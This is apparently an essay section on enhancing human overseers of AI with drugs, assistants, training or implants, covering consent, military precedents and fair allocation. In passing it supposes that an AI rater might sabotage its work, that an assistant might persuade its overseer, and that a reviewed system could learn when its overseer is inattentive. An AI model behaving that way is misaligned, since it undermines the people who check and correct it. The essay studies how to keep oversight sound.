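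The Norwegian result makes a fall as large as the one in the Polish study less likely, although the two studies counted different growths and a smaller loss is still possible. It also suggests that people don't learn much from using an assistant. Neither study shows what happens after years of use, or to a reviewer who never learned to work without AI.

The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without AI, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. Reviewers could work one shift in ten unaided, with faults planted by the laboratory in the work they review. These shifts would maintain their skill and show whether it was declining.

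### What training achieves

Practice at the task itself has produced some of the best results. When Jain and colleagues tested the same pool of participants again, unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent, though weaker raters may have dropped out. The search results and quotations no longer helped on the doubtful sentences, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made people less accurate. A drug trial on people new to the job could mislead in the same way, since practice might remove the drug's benefit.

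Knowledge of the subject seems to matter more for catching errors than familiarity with AI. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners in the programming language caught 16.7 percent of hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39.1 percent and advanced ones 57.1 percent. The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and participants rated their own skill. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Sánchez reports that wrong advice from a model led to worse diagnoses among 44 physicians, even though all of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI. That trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

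People who decide whether to release AI models need to judge probabilities, and a short course can improve that skill. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that about an hour of training made volunteers' forecasts of world events 6 to 11 percent more accurate than those of untrained volunteers. But those forecasters soon learned whether they were right, while someone who approves a model may never find out how close it came to causing harm.

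Checklists guard against forgotten steps, but their results have been uneven. In a 2009 study by Alex Haynes and colleagues, deaths after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent when eight hospitals introduced a safety checklist. A 2014 study of 101 hospitals in Ontario found no significant fall. A checklist for reviewers is easy enough to try, but they can fill it in as carelessly as they approve an agent's requests.

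Exercises meant to improve memory in general are the weakest option. In 2016, Monica Melby-Lervåg and colleagues combined the results of 87 publications and found that people improved on tasks like those they had practised, but found no convincing benefit for reasoning or schoolwork. Reviewers should spend their time looking for faults instead of doing memory exercises.

### Assistants and training compared with drugs

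The average benefit of AI assistance, 0.53, is about two and a half times the effect of a dose of methylphenidate on rested adults. In the example with planted faults, AI assistance would raise the number found from 60 to 65, and the drug would raise it to 62. The comparison is rough because the AI experiments measured a mix of accuracy, speed and quality on many kinds of work.

| Method | Time before it helps | What remains when it stops |
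|---|---|---|
| Stimulant drug | Hours | Little after a single dose, but regular use can cause dependence |
| AI assistant | Days or weeks | No direct benefit, and possibly some lost skill |
| Practice and education | An hour to several years | Most of the gain, if people keep using it |

A pill costs little, though medical supervision adds to the price. Simon Willison's estimate for OpenAI's agents implies a public price of $50 per million tokens. At that price, an assistant using 200,000 tokens a day for each of forty reviewers would cost $88,000 over 220 working days, less than hiring one more reviewer at $100,000 a year. The assistant would be worth its cost if it raised the team's catches by 2.5 percent, which is what one more reviewer would add.

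A laboratory can also replace an AI assistant whenever a better model appears, so the assistant's benefit, unlike a drug's, can grow as the systems under review improve. This advantage depends on the overseers being able to get a strong assistant. A drug that gives a fixed gain of 20 percent would offset about four weeks of AI progress if the recent pace continues. But a new assistant may share more errors with the systems under review than the old one did, and the laboratory has to test each replacement.

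### Whether a person who relies on AI is still overseeing

The World Economic Forum article argues that people who could no longer do the work unaided can't tell whether to intervene, so their approval becomes "a signature". The diagnosis trial gives this view some support, since physicians using GPT-4 scored well below GPT-4 alone.

People who answer yes can point out that all overseers depend on tools they couldn't replace. A radiologist can't see inside a patient without a scanner. Jain and colleagues add that people are the source of the values an AI should follow, that people can test the AI raters, and that an advanced AI rater might sabotage its work. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, want AI to collaborate with human researchers at every stage, which would give people more chances to steer it. They offer no experiment showing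 that people would steer it well, and they expect collaboration to speed up the development of superintelligence.

Unlike a radiologist's scanner, an AI assistant may share blind spots with the system it helps to check, because of how both were trained, and it can try to persuade the overseer. Relying on an assistant counts as oversight only if the overseer can sometimes discover that it is wrong and has the power to act on that.

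The director can measure this by planting faults that the assistant approves. If reviewers catch none of them, they may still decide what the system is for and be accountable for its use, but the laboratory shouldn't count them as a safeguard against the system's errors. Reviewers may catch more if they record their own verdict before they see the assistant's, since Jain and colleagues cite evidence that this reduces over-reliance. An enhancement is worth considering if treated reviewers catch more of the planted faults than untreated colleagues with the same assistant and practice.

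## Whether overseers may be asked or required to take enhancement

Even if a treatment passes that test and treated reviewers catch more faults, some of the forty reviewers will not want it. The laboratory can permit the treatment, encourage it or require it, and each step needs a stronger justification than the one before.

| Policy | What the laboratory does | What would make it defensible |
|---|---|---|
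| Permit | Lets reviewers use a legal treatment from their own doctor | Use doesn't make their work less safe, and refusing doesn't affect pay, duties or promotion |
| Encourage | Recommends the treatment or pays for it | Also, evidence that it helps with this job more than cheaper measures do, and advice from a doctor who doesn't answer to the laboratory |
| Require | Makes the treatment a condition of the job | Also, a large benefit, very little risk, no less invasive alternative, and a comparable post for anyone who refuses |

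A requirement is easier to defend for new applicants than for existing staff, because applicants know the terms before they give up another job.

The British Army officer Héloïse Goodley notes in *Pharmacological performance enhancement and the military* (2020) that Europe's convention on human rights and biomedicine allows a medical intervention only with "free and informed consent". A laboratory can fully inform its reviewers with a good leaflet and an honest doctor, but it is harder to make sure they are free to refuse.

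### How permission turns into pressure

Suppose the laboratory promotes the ten of its forty reviewers who find the most faults, and each starts with a 25 percent chance. A drug with an effect size of 0.2 becomes available, and nobody is ordered to take it. The first reviewer to take it has a 32 percent chance of promotion. If 39 reviewers take it, the one who refuses has a 19 percent chance. If that reviewer takes it too, everyone is back at 25 percent and all forty have the side effects. The laboratory still benefits, because each reviewer finds about two more faults in 100.

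Reviewers will feel the same pressure even if the drug doesn't work, as long as they believe that it helps their colleagues or that their manager thinks it does. Pressure at work already leads some people to take drugs. Dominik and colleagues cite reports from a large German health insurer in which 5 percent of employees aged 20 to 50 admitted in 2009 to using prescription drugs, without a medical reason, to improve their thinking or mood. In 2015 the figure was 6.7 percent, and the insurer's researchers put the true figure at about 12 percent.

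Loyalty can add to the pressure to take enhancement. Goodley expects soldiers to feel guilty if refusing a drug leaves their colleagues with more of the burden. An overseer who won't take a pill for night shifts may likewise leave colleagues with more of those shifts.

A laboratory that wants to permit a drug without requiring it should therefore set workloads by what untreated reviewers can manage. Managers shouldn't know who takes the drug, and the laboratory should stop ranking reviewers against one another on the scores the drug affects.

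### The argument for a duty to enhance

Some philosophers argue that people responsible for others' lives could acquire a duty to enhance themselves. Santoni de Sio, Faulmüller and Vincent (2014), in *How cognitive enhancement can change our duties*, make the case for surgeons and pilots:

1. Professional duties change with technology. Surgeons had no duty to disinfect their hands with carbolic acid while its benefits were unproven. Once it was known to be effective, cheap and safe, they could no longer refuse.
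2. Society already expects some people to take medicines that affect the brain for the sake of others. Drivers with epilepsy are an example.
3. Doctors have prescribed methylphenidate to children for decades, so society evidently considers its risks acceptable in some circumstances.
4. If a drug proved reasonably safe and effective, a court might therefore expect a tired surgeon to take it in an emergency, when nobody could take over and there was no time for a nap.

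Santoni de Sio and colleagues accept that taking an enhancing drug is far more invasive than washing your hands, and that nobody has shown that such a drug reduces fatal mistakes by surgeons or pilots. They cite a legal analysis by Imogen Goold and Hannah Maslen, who concluded that surgeons in England and Wales currently have no duty to take enhancing drugs. Goold and Maslen reached that conclusion because they had doubts about the drugs' benefits and side effects, so better drugs could change it.

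The second and third steps are weaker than they look. A driver with epilepsy benefits from the medicine and can avoid it by giving up driving. A child with ADHD is being treated for a disorder, and risks worth accepting for treatment may be too high for a healthy surgeon. A better comparison is compulsory continuing education, which Santoni de Sio and colleagues also mention. It requires professionals to give up sleep and free time for their clients' benefit, but not to put anything into their bodies.

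Most AI overseers don't meet the conditions. The measured gains from drugs are small, and no trial has tested the drugs on overseers' work. A second reader or an AI assistant is less invasive and probably helps more. Emergencies are also rarer than in surgery, because a monitor can often pause an agent until a rested colleague arrives.

The argument is strongest for a monitor who is alone at 4 a.m. with a system that nobody can safely pause, perhaps because it helps run a power grid. Even then, the laboratory can't cite as a justification an emergency that it created by putting only one person on the shift. Goodley similarly thinks armies shouldn't use drugs to make up for poor planning or a shortage of staff.

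The high stakes in AI would justify hiring more reviewers or delaying a release, and the laboratory should do those before requiring reviewers to take a drug. Someone could argue that the stakes are so high that even a tiny improvement creates a duty to take it. Suppose treating all forty reviewers lowers the yearly chance of a disaster that would kill a million people by one in ten million. That would save 0.1 lives a year on average. If the drug seriously harms one user in 1,000 each year, it would seriously harm 0.04 reviewers a year on average. The benefit is larger on these invented figures, but nobody could measure such a small change in risk, so the director would be imposing a known harm for a guessed benefit.

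A different objection is that enhancement creates too much responsibility. If people can improve their minds, others may blame them for every mistake that a better mind would have avoided. Gordon (2024) argues in *Cognitive Enhancement, Hyperagency, and Responsibility Explosion* that this worry doesn't justify resisting enhancement. But the worry still gives the director a reason to be careful, because a laboratory could blame a missed fault on the reviewer who declined a pill when the real cause was too little time to read the file.

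Other people's safety can also be a reason to forbid a drug. Dominik and colleagues suggest that protecting life and health could justify criminal rules for doctors or bus drivers whose drug use endangers others. US aviation rules do not allow commercial pilots to use stimulants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Management of Sleep and Fatigue in Military Aviation* (2021). If a drug makes reviewers overconfident, the director may have a duty to forbid them from using it while reviewing.

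### What military pilots could refuse

The best precedent comes from the US armed forces, which have long given pilots amphetamine, known as "go pills", to keep them awake. The pills' critics include General Merrill McPeak, who banned them in 1992 when he was Air Force chief of staff, ABC News reported in *U.S. Combat Pilots on Speed*. The Congressional Research Service dates the suspension to 1996 and says the Air Force lifted it in 2001, after considering a survey of pilots and four placebo-controlled studies.

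The Naval Strike and Air Warfare Center's *Performance Maintenance During Continuous Flight Operations* (2000), a manual for military doctors known as flight surgeons, shows how consent was supposed to work:

- The commanding officer could authorise stimulants only in combat or in exceptional operational circumstances.
- The flight surgeon explained the drug, and the pilot signed a consent form.
- The pilot tried the drug on the ground, on a day without flying.
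- The flight surgeon issued enough for one or two flights and later collected what was left.
- The pilot decided whether to take it.

By 2021, stimulant use was voluntary in every US military service and required approval from both the medical chain of command and an officer ranked colonel or higher, or the naval equivalent. The Congressional Research Service still listed whether use should ever be mandatory as a question for Congress.

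The Navy's manual also describes an Air Force squadron in the 1991 Gulf War whose commander made every pilot carry the pills but let them decide whether to take any. The commander carried them on every flight in the war zone and never took one. He also said the availability of pills had not led him to increase the squadron's workload.

An anonymous survey after that war found that 57 percent of the fighter pilots who replied had used stimulants during the fighting. The share ranged from 3 percent in one unit to 96 percent in another, and was higher in units that flew long patrols, perhaps because those pilots were more tired. But in the unit where 96 percent took stimulants, only about one pilot in 25 did not, and the survey can't show how free a pilot there felt to refuse. A laboratory could learn more by comparing teams that work the same shifts. If nearly everyone in one team takes the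 drug and hardly anyone in another does, the manager is a more likely explanation than fatigue.

The Air Force's consent form, which reporters quoted at the time, stated that nobody could punish pilots for refusing the pill, but that a commander might judge a pilot who refused unfit for a particular mission. A commander has good reason to ground someone who may fall asleep in the air. To avoid penalizing refusal itself, the laboratory should give everyone on a night shift the same alertness test, including those who took the drug, and send home anyone who fails.

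These rules came under scrutiny after 17 April 2002, when two American F-16 pilots, Majors Harry Schmidt and William Umbach, mistook Canadian soldiers near Tarnak Farms in Afghanistan for an enemy. Schmidt dropped a bomb that killed four of them and injured eight. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Pilots used pep pills before friendly fire bombing* reports that the Air Force had issued both pilots amphetamine, and that Umbach's lawyer argued it may have impaired their judgement. In a press report reposted on rave.ca, the pilots' lawyers said the men had felt they had to take the drug or lose the mission, and an Air Force general replied that each pilot makes the decision in the air.

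The case never established whether the drug contributed. The charges concerned other failures, such as attacking without making sure the target wasn't friendly. Goodley notes that the dose was low, about equal to several cups of coffee, and that trials found no increase in risk-taking among people kept awake for long periods. But those trials can't show whether the drug affected the pilot that night.

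The two men had faced up to 64 years in prison. Neither was court-martialed, and the general in charge reprimanded Umbach, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AF won't court-martial F-16 pilots*. Schmidt received a severe letter of reprimand after the Air Force dropped all but one of the charges, Chicago magazine reported in *Harry Schmidt's War*. The Air Force had supplied the drug and planned the mission, but the pilots took the blame. A reviewer who takes a drug at the laboratory's suggestion should know beforehand who will be held responsible for a bad decision made under its influence.

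Military doctors have conflicting loyalties to their patients and their commanders. *Enhanced Warfighters* (Lin, Mehlman and Abney, 2013) cites a proposal by Catherine and George Annas that soldiers should take enhancements only voluntarily and on the advice of a doctor who can't be ordered to prescribe them. A laboratory can meet that standard more easily than an army, by paying for an outside doctor it can't dismiss for saying no.

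Secrecy can also undermine consent. Britain vaccinated its troops against biological weapons before the 1991 Gulf War but classified the programme, and Goodley reports that many soldiers didn't know which vaccines they had received. An AI laboratory may have to keep an unreleased model secret, but that does not justify hiding anything about a treatment from the people taking it.

Soldiers have also agreed to obey orders to a degree that civilians have not. In the United States, the president can waive the requirement for their consent to some medical measures in exceptional circumstances. No company director has that power over employees. If the military still makes stimulants voluntary, a laboratory would need a very strong reason to require them.

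### An implant the employer can read

A brain implant is harder to stop using than a pilot's pills, because a reviewer can't easily take it out before the next shift. An implant also collects information. Jiang expects high-bandwidth devices to pick up fatigue, emotion and attention, as well as rejected words and cancelled actions.

An employer could use brain data to send tired overseers home, which would make everyone safer. It could also use the data to identify reviewers who distrust management, or to tell a reviewer after an accident that their brain had reacted to a warning they say they never saw. Overseers need more protection than most employees because they sometimes have to oppose their employer, and they can't prepare an objection in confidence if the employer can monitor their brain activity.

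If the laboratory decodes the signals with the system under review, or with a closely related model, that system also receives a record of when its overseer has stopped paying attention, and could learn from it. The decoder should therefore run on separate equipment that neither the laboratory's managers nor its models can access.

### Who maintains it and who takes it out

An implant needs batteries, software and someone to repair it. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (2026) describes how people who benefit from an experimental implant can lose this support after the trial ends. The manufacturer may stop making compatible parts or software, or go out of business, and insurers may refuse to pay for maintenance because the device is still experimental.

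*The ethics of explantation* describes a trial of deep brain stimulation for severe depression in which some participants improved and wanted to keep their implants, but could do so only if they or a donor paid. The project would pay for removal or a rechargeable battery, which is more than most sponsors cover.

Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, had an experimental implant that warned her of coming seizures. NeuroVista, the company that made it, ran out of money. She and her husband tried to buy the device, but it was eventually removed against her wishes. She later described this as losing part of herself.

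Brain implants can usually be removed, but not always completely. *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface* describes five people who chose to have electrode arrays removed after more than a year. Three had no complications. In every case, a thin membrane had grown over the array. One array came out with a small piece of brain tissue attached, though the patient returned to her usual activities the next day. In another patient, surgeons left part of the wires behind because removing them seemed unsafe.

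The bioethicist Joseph Fins argues that whoever implants a device in a trial should remain responsible for the person's care and its cost. A laboratory that implants a device in an overseer has an even stronger obligation, because the overseer had no illness to treat. This obligation has to continue after the overseer resigns, because threatening to resign is sometimes an overseer's last way to oppose an unsafe decision. The threat is much weaker if leaving means having surgery or keeping an implant that nobody maintains. The laboratory should therefore put the money for lifelong maintenance and removal into an independent fund before the operation.

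### Rules on neurotechnology and neural data

The most detailed international standard is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which the 194 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted in November 2025. On employment, it asks governments to ensure that:

- workers and their representatives share in decisions about neurotechnology before an employer introduces it;
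- each worker actively opts in, and can opt out at any time;
- employers don't use neural data for purposes the worker hasn't agreed to, or outside working hours;
- employers don't share the data outside the business without the worker's explicit approval.

The same protection covers eye movements, heart rate and other measurements that can reveal a mental state, so a laboratory can't avoid it by replacing a headband with a camera. For enhancement in general, UNESCO asks only that national rules not worsen inequality, lead to discrimination or compromise dignity. The Recommendation applies to devices and procedures that act on the nervous system, which appears to leave out ordinary pills. It is not legally binding, as Inside Privacy notes in *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*.

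The right to opt out at any time is easy to exercise with a headband, which the reviewer can take off. A reviewer with an implant can switch off the recording but may need surgery to remove the device. Any laboratory that follows the Recommendation should at least give the reviewer an off switch that the laboratory can't override.

Binding laws have more gaps. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, but only California's law covers people acting as employees. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. In the European Union, data protection authorities doubt that employees can freely consent to their employer's use of their data, because of the imbalance of power. The AI Act also bans systems that infer emotions at work from biometric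 data, except for medical or safety reasons. Fatigue doesn't count as an emotion under the ban, so a laboratory could still propose detecting it, subject to the other rules.

### A consent checklist for one drug and one implant

The director can test a request by writing down the answers before anyone signs. The table gives the answers for two invented requests. In the first, the laboratory wants to offer a monitor modafinil for one night because a rested replacement has fallen ill. In the second, it wants to offer healthy reviewers an implant that turns attempted speech into text.

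| Question | Modafinil for one night | Speech implant |
|---|---|---|
| What has the laboratory tried first? | Pausing the system, calling in other staff, naps and caffeine | A microphone, which gives most of the benefit |
| What is the evidence of benefit? | Some in people short of sleep, none from overseers' work | None in healthy people |
| What must the person be told? | Possible insomnia and overconfidence, and little evidence on repeated use | Risks of surgery, and that some parts may stay in the brain |
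| Can the person try it first? | Yes, under a doctor's supervision on a day off | No |
| What happens if they refuse? | They work only if they pass the usual alertness test, and lose no pay | They keep the same job and use a keyboard or microphone |
| Who sees the information? | The outside doctor, who tells the manager only whether the person is fit to work | The reviewer, who controls the recordings and the off switch |
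| Who pays if it goes wrong? | The laboratory, including for a day off to recover | An independent fund, for life |
| How does it end? | Consent expires with the shift, and the doctor collects unused pills | The person chooses whether to keep or remove it, even after resigning |

The director can approve the modafinil request if the monitor asks for the drug or accepts it without pressure, the outside doctor agrees, and work on the system can't be delayed. If the same request comes back the next month, the director should refuse it and hire another monitor. The implant request fails on the first two questions, even if a reviewer is willing to sign.

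## Who should get enhancement first

If a treatment clearly worked, the director might have more volunteers than places. Bostrom and Sandberg cite the bioethicist Leon Kass, who compared complaining about unequal access to a useless enhancement to complaining that contaminated food comes in small portions. Fairness therefore becomes pressing only when a treatment works and is scarce, for example because few surgeons can provide it. No such treatment exists yet, but people who hope for strong enhancement need to know how they would share it out.

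### Public judgement and private salary

A positional good, such as first place in a race, is valuable to its owner because others have less of it. If cognitive enhancement were purely positional, people would pay for it and accept its risks only to keep their place in the ranking. Bostrom and Sandberg reply that most mental abilities are useful even when everyone has them. A good memory still helps someone whose neighbours remember just as well, and a person who solves a shared problem benefits the neighbours too.

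Part of what an overseer gains from enhancement is positional, meaning it depends on outperforming other overseers. In the earlier promotion example, a drug that every reviewer took changed nobody's chances of promotion, but the team found more faults. Finding those extra faults matters most to the people the AI system would have harmed, while the reviewer who is promoted gets the salary and status.

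The benefit to the person enhanced can be large. Bostrom and Sandberg cite a 1995 estimate that one more IQ point raises income by 2.1 percent for men and 3.6 percent for women. At a salary of $100,000, 5 more points would be worth roughly $10,500 a year to a man and $18,000 to a woman. Part of that would come from doing better work and part from getting better-paid jobs that would otherwise have gone to other people.

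The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that the debate about enhancement has focused on private benefits. He calls this the Personal Goods Assumption, the belief that enhancement mainly benefits the people who receive it. *Enhancement and Civic Virtue* (Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues, 2014) explains his reply by comparing enhancement with education. A qualification that wins one applicant a job keeps another from getting it. But education also makes workers and their colleagues more productive, and some of them develop new medicines. Buchanan expects that the enhancements most likely to spread will raise productivity in the same way.

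His argument fits overseers unusually well, because their job is to protect other people. It also means that reviewers who have to pay for their own treatment will buy too little, since most of the benefit goes to others. Jefferson and colleagues give this as a reason for the state to subsidise enhancement. Reviewers could be required to repay the subsidy if they leave for a job building AI. Those who resign in protest should be exempt, because having to repay would discourage them from opposing their employer.

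Competition could still waste money. In *Enhancement and obsolescence*, Robert Sparrow warns of an enhanced "rat race". The danger depends partly on how fast the technology improves and whether people can upgrade what they have. A reviewer with an early implant might soon have to compete with recruits who have better ones. Whoever pays for the first implant should therefore decide in advance who will pay for upgrades.

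### Unfair competition and unearned advantage

Whether using an enhancement is cheating depends on the rules and purpose of the competition. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that picking up the ball is cheating in soccer but not in handball. If a laboratory offers a treatment only to people it has hired, it should test all applicants without the treatment. Otherwise, applicants who can buy it privately will have a better chance of getting the job.

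Some people object to enhancement even when everyone follows the rules. In *Enhancement & Desert*, Douglas examines the view that people who succeed with an enhancement generally deserve their rewards less than similar people who succeed without one. He imagines two students who win places on a doctoral programme, one with the help of a drug and the other through exceptionally careful preparation. Most people would say the second student deserves the place more. Douglas considers three possible reasons: the enhanced person used immoral means, made less effort, or shares responsibility for the success with someone else. He concludes that none of them supports the view in general.

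His distinction between kinds of activity is more useful to the director. Completing a marathon on roller skates defeats the purpose of the race. The purpose of landing an airliner, performing surgery or overseeing AI is the outcome, which an enhancement may improve. People protected from a dangerous system are no worse off if the reviewer found the fault with less effort than a colleague would have needed. The objection is stronger when a laboratory gives individual bonuses, but the laboratory can avoid the problem by rewarding the whole team.

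Natural talent is unearned too, and many supporters of enhancement conclude from this that the genetic lottery is unfair and that society should correct it. *Levelling the playing field* questions whether a natural condition that nobody brought about can be unfair. Even if it can't, a committee can still be unfair in choosing who gets scarce treatments.

### Wider inequality

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama fears that enhanced people will claim superior rights, and that the poorest countries will be left behind. Savulescu replies in *Enhancing Equality* that equality is a rule about how to treat people, whatever their differences. A caterer can still divide a cake equally among ten children if one of them has been changed. This shows that equal treatment would remain possible, but not that enhanced people would go on treating others as equals.

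Bostrom and Sandberg note that an enhancement could widen the gap between rich and poor while narrowing the gap between more and less able people. Its effect depends largely on whether it is expensive, like a good school, or cheap, like caffeine. Rules that raise prices or create black markets make access less equal, while competition and subsidies make it more equal. Bostrom and Roache (2009) add in *Smart Policy* that access to enhancing drugs often depends on finding a willing doctor, which favours people with good information and connections.

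Existing drugs might narrow the gap in ability, because they have tended to help weaker performers most. In studies that Mihailov and Savulescu cite, modafinil helped people with high IQs less. A future implant might widen the gap instead.

Savulescu would use such differences deliberately. He wants as many people as possible to have a "fair go", a reasonable chance of a good life, and suggests improving the cognitive abilities of everyone with an IQ below 100. Another paper, also titled *Enhancing equality*, proposes giving people from disadvantaged backgrounds access to enhancement and prohibiting it for privileged people. That might make competition for university places fairer, but it makes less sense for overseers. If a reviewer from a wealthy family couldn't have a treatment that would help them catch a dangerous fault, the people they protect would be less safe.

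Low prices may not prevent inequality. The Hastings Center's *Cognition Enhancement and Technological Unemployment* suggests looking at how advances in information technology affected different groups. Cheap computers helped programmers and analysts far more than clerks whose tasks the computers took over. Similarly, a cheap enhancement may be worth much more to someone with access to an unreleased AI model than to someone without that access.

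A government could avoid inequality by withholding the treatment until everyone can have it. Philosophers call this "levelling down", because it makes some people worse off without making anyone better off. In *Against Equality*, Savulescu imagines a society in which one group lives for up to 60 years and another for up to 120. He considers it absurd to make them equal by poisoning the second group's water. John Harris makes a similar argument by pointing out that hospitals don't withhold kidney transplants until there are enough kidneys for everyone.

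This reply works if those who miss out are no worse off than before, and they may even be safer when the people enhanced are overseers. It fails if enhanced people use their advantage against everyone else. Jefferson and colleagues consider the objection that an enhanced group could lobby better for itself, and answer that different groups often want the same things, such as sound economic policy. Overseers and the public both want to avoid a catastrophe, but their interests may differ when overseers' jobs or company shares are at stake.

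### Solidarity and the belief that talent is luck

The philosopher Michael Sandel argued in The Atlantic (2004) that successful people have a duty to help others because their talents are largely luck. He warned that if people saw talent as something they had chosen, the successful would take full credit for their success and think of everyone else as unfit. He compared this with health insurance, in which people share the cost of illness because they don't know who will become ill. If genetic tests could tell them, people likely to stay healthy would leave the scheme and everyone else would have to pay more.

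Jefferson and colleagues reply that some people wouldn't be able to afford enhancement and that nobody chooses their own genes. They see no reason to expect successful people to overlook this, and Sandel offers no evidence that they would. Savulescu reverses Sandel's argument, saying that a naturally gifted musician, like a lottery winner, feels no debt to those who were less lucky, but a musician enhanced by the state owes something to the taxpayers who paid for it. Like Sandel, he offers no evidence about how enhanced people would feel.

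The method of allocation may influence these feelings in overseers. Someone who receives a publicly funded treatment through a lottery has more reason to feel lucky than someone who outbids other applicants and can say they paid for it. Sandel's worry is therefore a stronger objection to selling places than to enhancement itself.

### Forty places and 400 applicants

Consider an invented case in which an international oversight body can give a safe, lasting treatment to 40 people. It has 400 applicants, all of whom have passed the same qualifying test:

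- 200 live in the country that builds the most advanced AI, and 80 of them already review the most dangerous systems.
- 120 live in other rich countries, and 16 of them review those systems.
- 80 live in poor countries, and 4 of them review those systems.

The treatment helps each of these 100 reviewers find an average of 6 additional serious faults a year. The other 300 applicants do different work, so treating them doesn't improve oversight unless they move into one of these posts. The 20 reviewers with the highest test scores find only 2 additional faults each, as the drug studies might suggest.

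The table shows one possible result for each rule. The figures for the lotteries are averages, rounded to whole people.

| Rule | AI-building country | Other rich countries | Poor countries | Reviewers of dangerous systems treated | Extra faults found per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | 34 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 48 |
| Role, with a lottery among the 100 reviewers | 32 | 6 | 2 | 40 | 240 |
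| Merit, by highest test score | 26 | 10 | 4 | 20 | 40 |
| Lottery among all 400 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 60 |
| Open access, once there is enough for everyone | 200 | 120 | 80 | 100 | 600 |

Selling the places favours people who are rich or expect the treatment to raise their salary. Applicants from poor countries get nothing, and the public gets little because most buyers work elsewhere. But at $20,000 a place, the sale would raise $800,000, enough for the body to employ eight more reviewers for a year at $100,000 each. If each of them found 60 serious faults, they would find 480 that year, in addition to the 48 found by treated buyers. Allocation by role would still find more faults in total by the end of the third year, because the treatment would keep working after the money had been spent.

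Allocation by role produces the most public benefit from 40 places. It also gives an advantage to people who already have desirable jobs, so any unfairness in past hiring affects who gets the treatment. The body can reduce this problem by opening the posts to all qualified applicants at regular intervals and treating people after it appoints them.

The highest scorers have the least to gain from enhancement, although allocating it by merit sounds fair. If the body instead chose the 40 reviewers who would improve most, they would find at least 280 more faults a year. Applicants might then do badly on a test on purpose to appear in need of treatment, so the body should also judge them by their past work.

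A lottery among all 400 gives everyone a 10 percent chance, and nobody can improve their chances with money or connections. But on average it gives 30 of the 40 places to people who don't review dangerous systems. Limiting the lottery to people whose posts involve reviewing these systems avoids this waste and keeps most of the protection against favouritism.

Open access eventually helps everybody, but some people have to be treated first. Suppose the body can treat 40 people in the first year and its capacity doubles annually. It could treat all 400 by the fourth year. If it gave priority to reviewers of dangerous systems, they would find 240 more faults in the first year and 600 more in each of the next two. Making everyone wait until the fourth year would mean missing those 1,440 faults for the sake of equality.

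Different theories of justice can favour allocating enhancement by role. *Enhancing Equality* describes utilitarians as aiming for the greatest total benefit, and the philosopher John Rawls as favouring whatever makes the worst-off people as well off as possible. Allocation by role meets the utilitarian aim, and it could also meet Rawls's if the worst-off people are the most exposed to harm from AI, even if none of them is enhanced.

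### Open access or a few trusted people

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen rejects giving intelligence amplification only to morally good people. He calls restricted access "largely infeasible" and ethically "very fraught". He thinks keeping an effective method from others would justifiably cause conflict. He feels this most strongly about reprogenetics, because parents already use the same technology to reduce their children's risk of disease. But he doesn't believe the inventor of a method has an absolute duty to share it immediately.

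He also argues, writing as tsvibt in the first part of the essay, that wide access is safer. Societies usually rely on a moral majority to restrain people who do wrong. If only a few people have a powerful technology, wrongdoers may capture it, or the people who have it may become wrongdoers. If everyone has it, the majority also becomes better at restraining wrongdoers.

One argument for instead starting with a small group is that wider enhancement could speed up AI development. Treating a few safety researchers would do little to help the people building dangerous systems, while treating everybody would help them too. Benson-Tilsen lists as a possible risk that AI developers would gain more than alignment researchers from large numbers of somewhat smarter people. A small first group also makes it easier to choose altruistic people, as Yudkowsky and Soares would, and to check whether enhancement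 has changed their motives before treating anyone else. Benson-Tilsen concedes that restricted access might be easier to defend as a way of reducing AI risk, and says he assumes open access partly because it is a stricter test of his case.

Enhancing a trusted group first also has risks. Benson-Tilsen warns that a large, close-knit group of early recipients might make the same mistakes about AI and fail to correct one another. Society might trust them too much, and they might persuade it to let them build AGI. Somebody also has to decide who is trustworthy, and those chosen may try to keep others out.

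The method determines whether an enhancement can be restricted. A hospital can limit who receives a difficult operation, but no laboratory can control who takes a pill that chemists can easily copy. Genetic methods would also be hard to restrict, because clinics in many countries already screen embryos.

Bostrom and Roache describe a compromise in which people would need an "enhancement licence" to have a risky treatment. To get one, they would have to show that they understood the risks and could handle them responsibly. Bostrom and Roache point out that the licence requirement would discriminate against poorly educated people, who may have the most to gain. That discrimination matters less among overseers, who have to pass a qualifying test anyway.

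A strong treatment should probably go first to a small group, chosen by role and then by lottery, with a published date for deciding whether to widen access. Safety is a good reason to start with a few people, but without a deadline it can easily become an excuse for never including anyone else. A mild, safe treatment doesn't need these restrictions.

### Other countries and the people overseers protect

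Keeping enhancement within one country could make AI more dangerous. Benson-Tilsen suggests that governments might pursue AGI more urgently if rivals were enhancing their own people and refusing to share the method. Sharing it would reduce governments' fear of those rivals. Buchanan has proposed an international organisation to help spread new enhancements to poor countries.

In the invented case, the oversight body could reserve 8 of its 40 places for applicants from poor countries, in line with their share of the applicants. Only 4 of those applicants already review dangerous systems, so the body would also have to appoint at least 4 more as reviewers. That would cost money, but the new reviewers might catch faults that others miss, for instance in languages that nobody else on the staff speaks.

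The money may be better spent on iodised salt in poor countries. Bostrom and Roache reported in 2009 that two billion people lacked enough iodine, and that iodine-deficient populations scored about 13 IQ points lower on average. Iodised salt cost about five cents per person per year, so the $800,000 from selling 40 places would supply 16 million people for a year. Iodine won't provide more overseers in time for the next AI model, but anyone who defends an expensive programme as a way to make humanity smarter should explain why iodine doesn't come first.

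Most of the people whom overseers protect will never apply for enhancement themselves. They include patients whose scans an AI system reads and families whose benefit claims it assesses. They still gain from better oversight when someone else is enhanced, as long as the overseers look for the faults that affect them. But an employer may prefer overseers to look for faults that would embarrass the company.

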